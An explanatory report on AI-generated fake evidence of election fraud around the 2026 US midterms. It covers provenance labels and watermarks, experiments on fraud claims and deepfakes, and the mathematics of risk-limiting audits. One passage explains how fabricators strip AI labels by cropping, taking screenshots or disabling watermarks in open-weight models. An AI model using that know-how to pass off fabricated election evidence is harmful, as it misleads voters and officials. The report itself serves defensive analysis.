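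AI companies have long found it easier to block fake images of famous people than fake scenes of ballot fraud. Greene et al. (2025) note that OpenAI rejected more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the major parties' candidates in the month before the 2024 election. A filter can look for a candidate's name, but a request for a scene of ballot fraud need not name anyone. Some tools did block such scenes. In August 2024, Michigan Public reported that ChatGPT Plus refused to draw drop-box stuffing. About two years later, the Brennan Center found that every tool it tested would produce fakes of this general kind.

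### Watermarks and provenance data

Chatbots are poor at recognizing AI-generated images by their appearance, so companies have tried to label these images when their tools create them. They use three kinds of label. A visible watermark is a logo on the picture. An invisible watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is a pattern in the image that people can't see but the company's software can detect. Provenance data is a record, attached to the file, of which tool made or edited it, often in a shared format called C2PA.

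California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, requires companies to include provenance data in the images they generate and to offer the public free detection tools. Norden pointed out to Hendrix that the law doesn't require one company's tools to read another's labels. A person with a suspicious image may therefore have to guess which companies' detectors to try and upload it to several. Ahmed (2026), in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, found that most chatbots didn't look for the labels. Gemini, the exception in the tests Norden described, read the provenance data, performed better, and told users that the data was only one piece of information.

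The labels worked well on the image of the Californian at the ballot box. Gemini's logo was still in the corner, and when Tuquero uploaded the picture, Google's detector found a SynthID watermark. The ballot box also had misspelled words on it. These clues allowed a fact-checker to settle the matter by 8 June, three days after the posts appeared, but people had still shared the image despite the AI tool's name on it.

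A careful fabricator can remove most of these clues. Cropping removes a logo, and a screenshot creates a new file without the original's provenance data. Invisible watermarks are harder to remove, but some tools never add one, and a person who runs a model with downloadable weights can switch the watermark off. A missing label is therefore weak evidence that a file was made without AI, although finding one is strong evidence that AI was involved.

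A hypothetical example shows how little it proves when an image passes a check for AI labels. Suppose 50 of 100 suspicious election images are AI-generated, and 30 of those have a label that the checker can read. The check catches those 30, but 20 of the 70 images that pass are still fake, or 29%. If fabricators switch to tools that add no labels and only 5 of the 50 fakes have one, 45 of the 95 images that pass are fake, or 47%, compared with 50% without any check. The people most determined to deceive are also the most likely to switch, so the check will mostly catch careless users and jokers.

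Even when an AI label is readable, an election official can't determine from it alone whether an allegation of fraud is true. Google's detector reported that the Californian image was "edited or generated" with Google AI, which doesn't distinguish altered photographs from invented ones. An honest witness who used an AI tool to brighten a dark photograph of real tampering might get the same result. A genuine video of workers moving ballot boxes has no AI label, but a false caption can still present it as evidence of theft.

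Social media companies could attach warnings to labelled material, and Meta's plan for the midterms includes reading C2PA data to do this. According to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation, found that platforms had moved some election oversight from professional fact-checkers to automated systems and users. X took down the original posts of the videos about Brown and Talarico and suspended the users, but copies remained online, some with hundreds of shares. The accord that AI and social media companies signed in Munich before the 2024 elections may have lapsed. Norden said in August 2026 that its website seemed to have disappeared and that nobody had recently reported on progress.

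### How many false fraud claims involve AI

Most of the prominent false claims about fraud in the November 2026 midterms didn't depend on AI. On election day a post claimed that the FBI had seized more than 20,000 fraudulent ballots from a storage locker in Houston, "all for Democrats". Lead Stories' *FBI Did NOT Find More Than 20,000 Fraudulent Ballots in Houston* (2026) traced the post to accounts that regularly publish satire, and the creator's Facebook page was categorised as "comedian". CNR's *美中期选举传言频现 多条被证伪* (2026), a Chinese state media report on midterm rumours, says users reposted the claim almost 10,000 times. The FBI told an American reporter that it had carried out no such operation. Someone with some local knowledge could also tell from the pictures, without forensic software, that the claim was false, because the vehicle had the markings of the FBI's Atlanta office and the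 ballots came from San Francisco.

Another claim used only genuine material, so a search for signs of AI would have found nothing. A man in Texas received a text message that told "Milton" where to vote, and he posted it beside an obituary for his grandfather, Milton Jordan, who had died 16 years earlier. Lead Stories' *Texas Text NOT Intended For Dead Man But Living Registered Voter* (2026) found from the county's registration list that the message was meant for a living voter in Harris County with the same name.

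Some claims had even less evidence to support them. Lead Stories' *NO Evidence Texas Opened Major Investigation Into 30,000 Cases Of Voter Fraud* (2026) found no official announcement or report from an established news outlet to back a claim about a huge inquiry after the midterms. The claims of Democratic interference on election day drew on real faults, such as a scanning problem in Westchester County, New York, that delayed the count until at least the next day. Deccan Chronicle's *US Midterm Polls* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the Republican congressman seeking re-election there as saying there were "no shenanigans".

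Fact-checkers chose these examples, so they don't show AI's share of the total, and neither do the available counts. EconoTimes reports that NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims, had recorded 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the midterms on 12 platforms by 26 October. Fourteen of the claims were about election fraud, and 17 began on X, but NewsGuard's count doesn't separate out those that used AI. The Wesleyan Media Project, which studies political advertising, identified more than 220 videos from the midterm campaign that contained some AI-generated material, according to CNR. One example is an advertisement from Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, with AI-generated versions of his opponents. That count measures campaigns' use of AI and has little to do with fabricated evidence of fraud.

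The evidence for 2024 also consists of judgements about major stories. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* concluded that AI did not drive two of the biggest false narratives of the campaign's last weeks, including the invented story about immigrants eating pets. The Brennan Center's *Gauging the AI Threat to Free and Fair Elections* agreed that AI had not disrupted that election, but expected larger effects later. No source gives a reliable percentage for either year. Nearly all of the best-documented false fraud claims of 2026 would have been possible in 2016, and the clearest exception is the June image from California.

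### Whether cheaper fakes change the problem

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* cites an eight-country survey in which 84% of people were concerned about the use of AI to create fake content. Sceptics answer that a shortage of false material never limited its spread, because people have a fixed amount of attention and mostly share what fits their existing beliefs. Someone who believed in widespread fraud could always find an old clip, a misleading chart or a comedian's post, so more fakes add little.

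The midterm cases support this. The Houston post spread widely with pictures from the wrong cities, and the Californian image spread with a Gemini logo, which suggests that realism wasn't what made people share them. The fake Biden call in New Hampshire points the same way. PolitiFact reports that the magician who made the audio needed 20 minutes and one dollar. If cost had been the main obstacle, other people should have produced many such calls in 2024, and PolitiFact observes that the episode stood out partly because nobody repeated it. (The $6 million fine may have had something to do with that.)

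The reply is that national rumours are the wrong thing to measure. Before the 2024 election, Protect Democracy's *How generative AI could make existing election threats even worse* described AI as an "accelerant and amplifier" of existing threats. AI could have this effect in three ways. It can increase the volume of fakes, since one person with Grok's 100 prompts could produce a batch in an afternoon. It can also produce them fast enough to exploit a real event, so that if a scanner broke in the morning, matching "leaked" footage could appear by lunchtime. Finally, it can add local detail, such as the name of a real precinct or a copy of the county's logo, and the fake may circulate in a neighbourhood group that no national fact-checker monitors.

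Officials can't ignore a specific allegation as readily as the public can. If a county received 200 clips that each named a different polling place, and staff needed two hours to check the records for each, the work would take 400 hours, or a week of full-time work for ten people. Arizona's counties had 16 days between the midterms and their certification deadline, and the same staff were also counting late ballots and conducting the canvass. The clips could take up this much staff time without reaching a large audience if someone filed them as formal complaints.

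So far this is mostly a prediction. None of the reports on the 2026 midterms describes a county facing hundreds of fabricated clips, although the tools could already produce them. The demand argument explains the public record better, so there is little reason to blame AI for most of the fraud claims Americans saw in November. That argument is weaker when an allegation has to persuade only a few people, such as a judge or the members of a county election board. In Forsyth County, Georgia, only one board member was needed to bring the ELLY-based challenge.

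## What false fraud claims do to public belief

A fraud claim can discredit a whole election only if it changes what many voters believe. Researchers have measured that change mostly with text, using claims that politicians made without AI. Their results are a baseline for judging what fabricated videos and documents might add.

### Fraud tweets after the 2018 midterms

Just after the 2018 midterms, while officials were still counting votes, Donald Trump, Florida's governor Rick Scott and other prominent Republicans alleged fraud on Twitter without evidence. Berlinski, Doyle and colleagues (2021) used these tweets in an experiment, reported in *The Effects of Unsubstantiated Claims of Voter Fraud on Confidence in Elections*. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 4,283 Americans online in December 2018 and January 2019, and the researchers randomly assigned respondents to four groups. The first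 group read non-political tweets. The second read four tweets alleging fraud, and the third read those four and four more. The fourth read the original four followed by four fact-checks from the Associated Press, PBS NewsHour and the New York Times. Everyone then answered questions about the election, such as how fairly officials had managed the count, and the researchers combined seven answers into one confidence score.

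Four fraud tweets lowered the score modestly, by 0.147 standard deviations (SD), and eight lowered it by 0.168 SD. The difference between the two could be chance. Berlinski and colleagues report an SD of 0.92 for the question about managing the count, which had a four-point scale. If answers to that question fell as much as the overall score did in SD terms, the effect of four tweets was equivalent to about one person in seven answering one step lower.

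Eight tweets alleging fraud lowered confidence in elections by 0.27 standard deviations among Republicans and 0.34 among people who approved of Trump, but did not significantly lower it among Democrats. All the claims came from Republicans, so the experiment can't show whether Democrats would react the same way to fraud claims from their own leaders.

Confidence among people who also read the fact-checks was still 0.092 SD below that of the group that saw no fraud claims. The fact-checks reversed 0.055 SD of the 0.147 SD fall, or over a third, but the experiment was too small to distinguish that from no effect. An 80% chance of detecting an effect that size, the usual standard, would have required about 5,200 people per group, and four equal groups would have had about 1,070 each. The overall result therefore doesn't establish that fact-checks fail. Among Republicans, who most needed the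 repair, fact-checks made little difference, with a fall of 0.184 SD without them and 0.176 SD with them. The choice of messenger may be part of the reason, since Carey, Fogarty and colleagues later raised Americans' confidence with corrections from credible sources who were speaking against their own interest. They also raised it with prebunking.

The tweets had not questioned whether ballots were secure from tampering, and they had no effect on people's beliefs about that. They also had almost no effect on support for democracy.

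Nobody in the experiment was interviewed again, so it is unclear how long the damage lasted. In another experiment, before the 2024 election, UC San Diego researchers found that official videos about election security raised trust, but that the gain had disappeared a week later. The effect of a few fraud tweets may fade as quickly, although real voters can see the same claim every day for months.

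Berlinski and colleagues cite research that surveyed the same voters during and after the 2016 campaign, in which Trump repeatedly alleged fraud. His voters' confidence did not measurably change before the election, and it rose after he won.

### The winner effect

The rise in confidence among Trump's voters in 2016 is an example of the winner effect, in which people become more confident that an election was sound when their side wins and less confident when it loses. In 2026 the Democrats did better than the Republicans.

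The States United Democracy Center, a group that supports state election officials, worked with YouGov to interview the same 1,222 Americans before the midterms (26 to 30 October) and after them (7 to 16 November). Its *Survey* of 2 December reports that the share who were completely or fairly confident that American elections are free, fair and secure rose from 47% to 54%. Among Democrats, it rose from 56% to 73%. Among Republicans, the share with little or no confidence rose from 34% to 39%, while independents hardly changed. Confidence therefore moved in opposite directions in the two parties, but the sizes of the shifts can't be compared directly because the Democratic figures measure high confidence and the Republican figures measure low confidence.

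These changes can't have been a response to completed checks of the count, because the last interviews took place on 16 November, eight days before North Carolina's state board was due to finish its canvass. Much the same offices and equipment also served voters of every party.

Surveying people before and after an election doesn't show whether they are reacting to the result or to having taken part in the election. Grant, Flores and colleagues (2021), in *When election expectations fail*, separated the two in 2020, when several days passed between the end of voting and the announcement of a winner. They randomly assigned 1,236 people to answer either in the week after election day, when the outcome was still mostly unknown, or in the following week, after news organisations had declared Joe Biden the winner. On a five-point scale of confidence that votes were counted as intended, Democrats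 averaged 3.92 in the first week and 4.37 in the second, while Republicans averaged 2.99 and 2.79.

Voting had ended before both weeks, so it can't explain the change. But Trump and his allies were alleging fraud throughout, and people who answered in the second week had heard more of these claims. The design therefore can't separate the effect of the result from the effect of another week of allegations.

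In both surveys, people's confidence in the national count changed more than their confidence in their own vote. In 2026, confidence that votes were counted as intended rose by 8 points for the nation, 6 points for people's own votes (from 74% to 80%), 4 points for their communities, and 3 points for their states. In 2020, Republicans' confidence in the national count fell from 2.64 to 2.33. Their confidence in their own vote fell from 3.35 to 3.24, a change small enough to be due to chance. This is a problem for election officials because a county can open its records to its own voters, but voters on the losing side mostly doubt the counts in distant counties.

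### How a loss can look like evidence of fraud

The obvious explanation for the winner effect is that people believe what they want to believe. Dartmouth's *Debunking False Beliefs Requires Tackling Belief Systems* (2023) describes another, which Rotem Botvinik-Nezer, Matt Jones and Tor Wager proposed that year. They surveyed more than 1,600 Americans on 4 November 2020, while six key states were still counting votes. Each person said who they wanted to win, who would win an honest vote, and how likely fraud was to affect the outcome. The researchers then showed each person a map with either Biden or Trump, chosen at random, as the hypothetical winner and asked about fraud again.

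Supporters of both parties believed more in fraud when the map showed their candidate losing, and less when it showed him winning. About a third of the sample attributed a hypothetical loss almost entirely to fraud. A model could predict these changes using only three beliefs that people held before they saw the map: how likely fraud was, who would win the true vote, and which side would benefit from fraud. The model contained no information about which outcome people wanted.

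A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Let *p* be the chance, in a voter's mind, that most people voted for her side. Let *f* be the chance that somebody rigged the result, and *b* the chance that the riggers, if there were any, belonged to the other side. Assume that a rigged election goes to the riggers and an honest one to the majority. By Bayes' rule, after her side loses she should believe that the result was rigged with probability

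*f* *b* / [*f* *b* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)].

Suppose she starts with a 10% suspicion of rigging (*f* = 0.1), thinks the other side would be responsible for any rigging nine times out of ten (*b* = 0.9), and is 90% sure that her side is more popular (*p* = 0.9). The formula gives 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09), so the loss alone raises her suspicion from 10% to 50%, because an honest defeat seemed as unlikely to her as a stolen election. A voter with the same suspicions who thought the contest was a toss-up would go from 10% to 17%.

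The table adds a fabricated video and a third voter, who is even surer than the other two of her side's popularity. All three consider the video three times as likely to appear if the result was rigged as if it was not.

| Belief that own side is more popular | Suspicion after a win | Suspicion after a loss | After a loss and the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 17% | 38% |
| 90% | 1% | 50% | 75% |
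| 98% | 1% | 83% | 94% |

All three treat the video in exactly the same way, but it leaves one of them doubtful and another almost certain.

The model may also explain why Trump's claims in 2016 seemed to have so little effect. Suppose a campaign of false claims raises the 90% voter's initial suspicion from 10% to 20%. If her side wins, her suspicion falls to about 3%, and a pollster would notice no effect. If it loses, her suspicion rises to 69%, instead of 50% without the campaign. So claims made before an election could do most of their damage only when the side that believes them loses.

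The effect of a rebuttal also depends on how much more likely a voter thinks it is after an honest election than after a fraudulent one. Suppose she puts the chance of fraud at 50%. An official report that she considers ten times as likely after an honest election would lower that to 9%. If she thinks officials would publish the same report either way, she should stay at 50%, however good the report is.

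Evidence from real elections fits parts of this account. *Suspicious Minds* used a national survey of people interviewed before and after the 2020 election. Losing voters who had not expected to lose lowered their rating of the election's integrity by about half a point more than losing voters who had expected it. Voters on the winning side who had not predicted Biden's victory also lowered their rating, but by less. Wishful thinking can't easily explain the drop among these winning voters, since they got the result they wanted.

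Expectations can form during the count as well. Across seven studies with American and British participants, *Stop the Count!* found that people who watched partial results come in were more likely to suspect fraud when the eventual winner took the lead late. Counting mail ballots last is enough to cause this suspicion, even without a false claim, if those ballots favour one side.

Being well informed does not protect people from believing false fraud claims if their information comes from their own side. A *Research note* in Harvard's Misinformation Review reports a survey taken three days after news organisations declared Biden the winner. Most of the Trump voters surveyed believed that fraud was widespread, and those with more political knowledge were especially likely to believe it.

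The main weakness of the Bayesian account is that it doesn't explain people's starting beliefs. People tend to think that their own side is more popular and the other side more dishonest, and wishful thinking may well be why. If so, the bias is still present, but it enters before the updating that the model describes. Sound updating can also lead to an unreasonable conclusion. *Noise, Fake News, and Tenacious Bayesians* argues that people who still thought the 2020 election was rigged after courts had dismissed one lawsuit after another could have been reasoning consistently from badly skewed starting beliefs. Still, the account is more useful in practice than "people believe what they want". It implies that rebutting one video leaves a voter's belief about her side's popularity unchanged, and that belief may be the main reason she believes the fraud claim.

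### Whether deepfake video persuades more than text

*Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) found that professionally made deepfakes (realistic fake videos) were no more convincing than the same false story in audio or text. According to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, 5,724 Americans took part in autumn 2020. They scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed, where some saw an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, then a recent candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination. The video deceived 42% of the people who saw it, compared with 44% for the audio version and 42% for the text.

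In a follow-up task, people sorted eight clips into real and fake. They were best at spotting the dramatic fakes: 89% recognised a fake video of Trump announcing his resignation, but only 21% recognised one of Hillary Clinton making an unremarkable point about tax. If fraud videos work the same way, a dull clip of a worker carrying a box through a side door would be more believable than a tearful confession.

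Later experiments disagree about video's advantage:

- *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) tested homemade deepfakes on 443 people. The fakes gave some viewers false memories of scandals that never happened, and in some cases cut the number who said they would vote for the politician by up to 20%, but they were not consistently more effective than plain text.
- Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, found the opposite in an experiment with 2,085 people. Fake videos of sex, corruption or prejudice scandals did substantial harm to politicians' reputations, and text-only fakes did not. Fact-checks reduced the harm.
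- Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes a newer study in which support for a politician fell even among viewers who suspected a fake. Fact-checks did not repair all of the damage.

The studies may disagree partly because the researchers measured different things. A viewer can decide that a clip is probably fake and still think a little less of the person in it, so tests of belief and tests of reputation can produce different results. The fakes have also improved since 2020. In a Utah Valley University study, almost 60% of those who saw a deepfake said it was real, compared with only 50% of those who saw a genuine video, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*. These figures suggest that viewers could not tell the two apart.

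Video seems somewhat better than text at damaging a person's reputation, but apparently nobody has shown that it has a large or reliable advantage in making people believe a false story. This fits the record of the midterms, when crude fakes and genuine material with false captions spread well.

Chatbots could persuade differently, by arguing with one person at length. A January 2026 paper states its finding in its title, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. But a field experiment published in November, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), suggests that sustained exposure in ordinary life changes political views much less than people fear. The two results are compatible if it is easier to give someone a new belief about an unfamiliar plot than to shift their established politics, though believing a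 claim of election fraud involves some of both.

### The liar's dividend

Convincing fakes also help people deny real evidence, a benefit called the liar's dividend. If a genuine recording shows a worker destroying ballots, the worker can say that AI made it.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched a report of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had said something offensive. In most of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw him dismiss the story as misinformation. One version of the dismissal stressed how hard it is to know what is true nowadays, and another blamed his opponents.

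The tactic worked against written reports. The appeal to uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 SD, and the attack on opponents raised it by 0.21 SD. These effects are slightly larger than the drop in confidence in elections caused by four fraud tweets. In the first experiment, the share of people who would not support him fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Voters from the other party also became less opposed to him.

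The tactic mostly failed against video. Of four comparisons, only the one in which the politician blamed his opponents in November 2022 showed a gain, of 0.14 standard deviations.

It is doubtful that deepfakes explain much of this. Calling a written story misinformation worked 0.10 SD better than apologising, but not significantly better than simply denying the story, which politicians have always been able to do. The tactic also didn't lower people's general trust in the media compared with saying nothing. In one experiment, a fact-check eliminated the politician's gain, though that gain was small.

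The reassuring result for video is also the one most likely to be out of date, because Schiff and colleagues finished their fieldwork in November 2022, before the public had easy access to realistic video generators. Dismissing a real video as AI-generated is far more plausible now. Barari and colleagues had already found in 2020 that partisans were more likely to doubt a real video when it reflected badly on their own side. Only 20% of Democrats accepted as authentic a real clip of Barack Obama hinting to Russia's president at a deal after the election, compared with 50% of Republicans.

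People in these experiments were readiest to dismiss written evidence. None of the experiments involved election records, but the results suggest that election offices are vulnerable, because most of their evidence consists of written logs, totals and signed forms. Footage from a counting room may have been harder to dismiss in 2022 than it is today. Paper ballots have an advantage over both, because a doubter can ask to watch people recount them.

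### Effects on what people do

Much less is known about whether false fraud claims change behaviour. Berlinski and colleagues did not measure turnout and left it for future research. Someone who thinks the count is rigged may see no point in voting, or may turn out in anger and bring a neighbour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) indicates that AI can affect conduct as well as opinion, but it doesn't establish whether a fake video of ballot fraud would raise or lower turnout.

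The clearest case of violence is the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, when a crowd tried to stop Congress from certifying Biden's victory after a "Stop the Steal" rally. Many observers partly blamed Trump's false claims. The link is hard to dispute, since the rally was about those claims, but one event can't show how many people a claim must convince before some turn violent. A small average change in a survey is a poor guide to the risk of violence, because a few hundred people can storm a building or frighten the staff of a county office.

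Threats to election officials are difficult to study for the same reason, and no researcher could ethically spread a false claim to see whether threats follow. The experiments on fraud claims and deepfakes described above did not measure threats. Some pressure on officials comes from the government. ABC News' *About 6 in 10 Americans are confident the election will be conducted* (October 2026) reported that the Trump administration had threatened to prosecute California officials who knowingly counted noncitizens' ballots, although there is no evidence that noncitizen voting is widespread.

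People in power can also act on a fraud claim that the public doesn't believe. Myanmar's army justified its February 2021 coup by alleging fraud in the previous election. The claim could serve as a pretext without persuading most voters.

The largest gap in this research is the effect of AI-made evidence of fraud. The deepfake experiments used scandals about politicians, and the fraud experiment used tweets. None of them showed people a fabricated video of ballot tampering and then measured their confidence in the result. In the closest attempt, an Australian study titled *AI-Generated Political Information and Democracy*, Biddle, Chernykh and Sanhueza Petrarca (2025) registered a plan to give about 3,500 adults short written scenarios and test how the use of AI affects their view of an election's integrity and their trust in the authorities who investigate. Written scenarios can show how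 people feel about AI in elections, but not how they would react to a realistic video from their own county on the night their candidate lost.

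## How a risk-limiting audit works

A full hand count of a large contest with doubters watching is slow and expensive. Mohanty, Akinyokun and colleagues (2019) add in *Auditing Indian Elections* that the public can hardly tell whether such a count was accurate. A risk-limiting audit (RLA) gives observers much less to follow. In the 2008 presidential election, for example, Californians cast 13.7 million ballots, and Barack Obama reportedly won 61.1% of the state's vote. Lindeman and Stark (2012) calculated in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* that auditors could have expected to confirm his victory there at a 10% risk limit by reading about 97 ballots.

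The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit fails to correct the outcome if the reported outcome is wrong. An audit with a 10% limit therefore has at least a 90% chance of correcting a wrong outcome.

### From published results to a full hand count

Before a risk-limiting audit starts, the risk limit has to be fixed and the compliance audit of the paper ballots has to be done. Mohanty and colleagues want the limit set by law or regulation, so that auditors can't adjust it to give a contest more or less scrutiny.

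Officials then commit to their results by publishing the totals and, for some methods, the machine's reading of every ballot. Stark (2022), in *ALPHA*, compares this to submitting an expense report before the auditor asks for receipts. Without the commitment, someone who learned which ballots the auditors would check could correct the records for those ballots alone.

The auditors also need a ballot manifest, a list of where all the paper ballots are and how many each container holds. Lindeman and Stark give an example with 822 ballots in three batches of 230, 312 and 280. The auditors treat the first batch as ballots 1 to 230, the second as 231 to 542, and the third as 543 to 822. Ballot 254 is then the 24th ballot in the second batch. The manifest should not come from the voting machines, because an attacker who controlled them could leave out a batch, and the auditors would then never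 draw a ballot from it.

Next, the auditors choose ballots at random in a way that observers can check. They roll dice in public to produce a string of digits called a "seed", then enter it into a pseudorandom number generator, a program that turns the seed into a long list of numbers that looks random. The same seed always produces the same list, and the generator that Lindeman and Stark recommend uses a public formula, SHA-256, so an observer can run it on a home computer and get the same ballot numbers. A small change in the seed gives a completely different list, so nobody can predict which ballots the auditors will draw without predicting the dice. Lindeman and Stark advise against letting officials pick ballots themselves, drawing slips of paper, or using proprietary software such as Excel, because observers can't verify that these methods are fair.

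If the list begins with 254, the auditors open batch 2, count to the 24th ballot and read the vote by hand, following rules they set in advance for unclear marks. If the same number comes up twice, the ballot counts twice. If they can't find a ballot, they treat it as a vote against the reported winner, so that missing ballots never make the result look more reliable.

After each ballot, or each group of ballots, the auditors calculate how strong the evidence is for the reported outcome. If it is strong enough, they stop and the outcome stands. Otherwise they draw more ballots. They may switch to a full hand count at any time, and they eventually have to if the evidence never becomes strong enough. The hand count then replaces the reported result. Only the full hand count can change the result, so an RLA can't overturn a correct outcome unless that count is wrong.

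### The BRAVO rule

*BRAVO* (Lindeman, Stark and Yates, 2012) describes the simplest widely used way to measure the evidence. In this ballot-polling method, auditors read a random sample of ballots, much as a pollster interviews a random sample of voters. The auditors need the reported totals and a manifest, but no other data from the voting system.

Let *p* be the reported winner's share of the votes in a two-candidate contest, and let α be the risk limit. The auditors keep a running number *T*, which starts at 1.

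- For each ballot with a vote for the reported winner, they multiply *T* by 2*p*.
- For each ballot with a vote for the loser, they multiply *T* by 2(1 − *p*).
- For a ballot with no valid vote in the contest, they leave *T* unchanged.
- They stop and confirm the outcome when *T* reaches 1/α.

With a reported result of 55–45 and a risk limit of 5%, the auditors multiply *T* by 1.10 for each vote for the winner and by 0.90 for each vote for the loser, and stop when *T* reaches 20. Three votes for the winner and two for the loser bring *T* to only 1.08. Even if every sampled ballot were for the winner, the auditors would need 32 ballots to stop.

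Each multiplier is the chance of drawing that vote if the reported share is right, divided by the chance if the contest was a tie. For a vote for the winner, those chances are *p* and ½, so the multiplier is 2*p*. For a vote for the loser, they are 1 − *p* and ½, so the multiplier is 2(1 − *p*). When *T* reaches 20, the sample is 20 times as likely under the reported result as under a tie.

With more than two candidates, the auditors keep a separate *T* for the winner against each loser. In an example from Mohanty and colleagues, Priya has 50,000 votes, Shyam 30,000 and Ramith 20,000. Priya has 62.5% of the votes cast for either her or Shyam, and 71.4% of those cast for either her or Ramith. At a 5% risk limit, the auditors need to check at least 14 ballots, and 123 on average if the reported totals are right.

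### Why the rule caps the risk

Suppose that the contest was really a tie, which an RLA treats as a wrong outcome. Each vote drawn is then equally likely to be for either candidate, so the average multiplier is

½ × 2*p* + ½ × 2(1 − *p*) = 1.

*T* then behaves like the money of a gambler making fair bets. At 55–45, she bets a tenth of her money on every draw, so each ballot multiplies it by 1.10 or 0.90. If the reported winner actually lost, votes for that candidate come up less than half the time, so the average multiplier is below 1 and the bets are unfavourable.

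A gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair or unfavourable bets can't expect to finish with more than $1 on average. Suppose she plans to quit if she ever reaches $20, and let *r* be the chance that she does. She never has less than nothing, so her average final amount is at least 20*r*. That average can't exceed $1, so *r* can't exceed 1/20, or 5%. Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939, states this in general form for an audit of a wrong outcome:

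P(*T* ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

The auditors can confirm a wrong outcome without a full hand count only by reaching 1/α, so the chance that they confirm one this way is at most the risk limit.

Because of the word "ever", auditors can recalculate *T* after every ballot and stop as soon as it is high enough. Mohanty and colleagues warn that ordinary significance tests don't allow this. Those tests assume a sample size fixed in advance, so someone who keeps adding data and retesting will get false positives far more often than the stated rate.

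The proof also holds regardless of why the outcome is wrong, so the limit applies equally to a programming error and to malicious software from an attacker, human or AI, who knows exactly how the audit works. To get around the limit, the attacker would have to predict the dice rolls or tamper with the paper.

### What a 5% risk limit means

A 5% risk limit means that if the reported outcome of a contest is wrong, the audit has at most a 5% chance of failing to correct it. The limit doesn't measure how often reported outcomes are wrong. People can easily misread it as a 5% chance that the announced winner lost, and someone making a false allegation could quote it as an official admission of doubt.

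Suppose, as in the earlier example about videos, that the wrong candidate is announced in one contest in a thousand. Out of 100,000 contests, 100 would have a wrong reported outcome. Audits with a 5% risk limit would miss at most 5 of them on average, and would not change the 99,900 correct outcomes. The chance that a final result is wrong would therefore be at most 5 in 100,000, or one in 20,000.

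How much a sceptic should still doubt the result after an audit depends on how much she doubted it before. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the wrong candidate was announced. If an audit with a 5% risk limit confirms the outcome from a sample, that chance should fall to about 5%. If she starts at 90%, it should fall only to about 31%, or to about 8% with a 1% risk limit. These figures assume she accepts that the ballots are genuine.

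Five per cent is also the worst case, and BRAVO comes close to it only when the true result is a tie. Suppose that the machines report 51–49 for candidate A, but B really won 51–49. The multipliers are 1.02 and 0.98, and a ballot for A comes up 49% of the time. Cubing them gives an average of

0.49 × 1.02³ + 0.51 × 0.98³ ≈ 1.

So *T*³ behaves like the money in a fair game. For *T* to reach 20, *T*³ has to reach 8,000, and by Ville's inequality the chance of that is about one in 8,000. An attacker who steals a contest by a clear margin therefore has far less than a 5% chance of getting past the audit.

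### How many ballots polling takes

The expected sample size follows from how quickly *T* grows. If the reported share is exactly right, each ballot changes the natural logarithm of *T* by an average of

*p* ln 2*p* + (1 − *p*) ln 2(1 − *p*).

At 55–45, the logarithm of *T* rises by an average of 0.00501 per ballot. *T* reaches 20 when its logarithm reaches ln 20, or about 3.00, which takes about 600 ballots (3.00 / 0.00501). The last ballot usually takes *T* slightly past 20, and allowing for this raises the estimate to about 610. At 51–49, the average rise is only 0.0002 per ballot, so the auditors should expect to read about 15,000 ballots. In Stark's simulations, the averages were 598 ballots at 55–45 and 14,930 at 51–49.

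*DiffSum* (2015), a note by Rivest, approximates the number of ballots auditors need to check as 2 ln(1/α)/*m*², where α is the risk limit and *m* is the margin as a fraction of the votes. Halving the margin quadruples that number. The formula does not include the number of ballots cast, which is why 97 ballots could be enough for California. Auditing a fixed percentage can therefore mean checking too few ballots in a small contest and far more than necessary in a large one. In a 55–45 contest, one per cent of 5,000 ballots is 50, which is too few, while one per cent of 5 million is 50,000, about 80 times as many as auditors need. In August 2026, MIT Election Lab counted seven states that required RLAs and 36 that required traditional audits.

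Most contests aren't close, so their audits usually need few ballots. Lindeman and colleagues calculated the expected BRAVO sample for 255 state-level presidential contests between 1992 and 2008 and found a median of 307 ballots per state. But *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) estimates that a sample of the expected size is enough only a bit more than half the time, so an office that draws only that many has a good chance of needing more. For roughly a 90% chance of finishing in one round, auditors need to draw two to four times the expected number.

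Sampling saves little work when a contest is both small and close. Stark simulated audits of 20,000 ballots in which the winner had 51% of the vote. The auditors sampled at most 2,000 ballots, then switched to a full hand count if they had not confirmed the outcome. They read more than 17,000 ballots on average under every method he compared, so officials in such a contest might as well count every ballot from the start.

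### Comparing ballots with the machine's records

A ballot-comparison audit checks each sampled ballot against the machine's record of it. Before drawing any ballots, the auditors add up the published records to see whether they produce the reported winner. If they don't, the result has already failed. Otherwise, the auditors use the sample to assess whether enough of the records could be wrong to change the winner.

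Let μ be the reported margin in votes divided by the number of ballots cast. The worst error on one ballot is recording a vote for the loser as a vote for the winner, which inflates the margin by two votes. If the outcome is wrong, the total error must be at least as large as the reported margin, so at least a fraction μ/2 of the records are wrong. The chance that *n* random draws miss all of them is at most (1 − μ/2)*ⁿ*. At a margin of 10%, this bound is 0.95*ⁿ*, which falls below 5% at 59 ballots.

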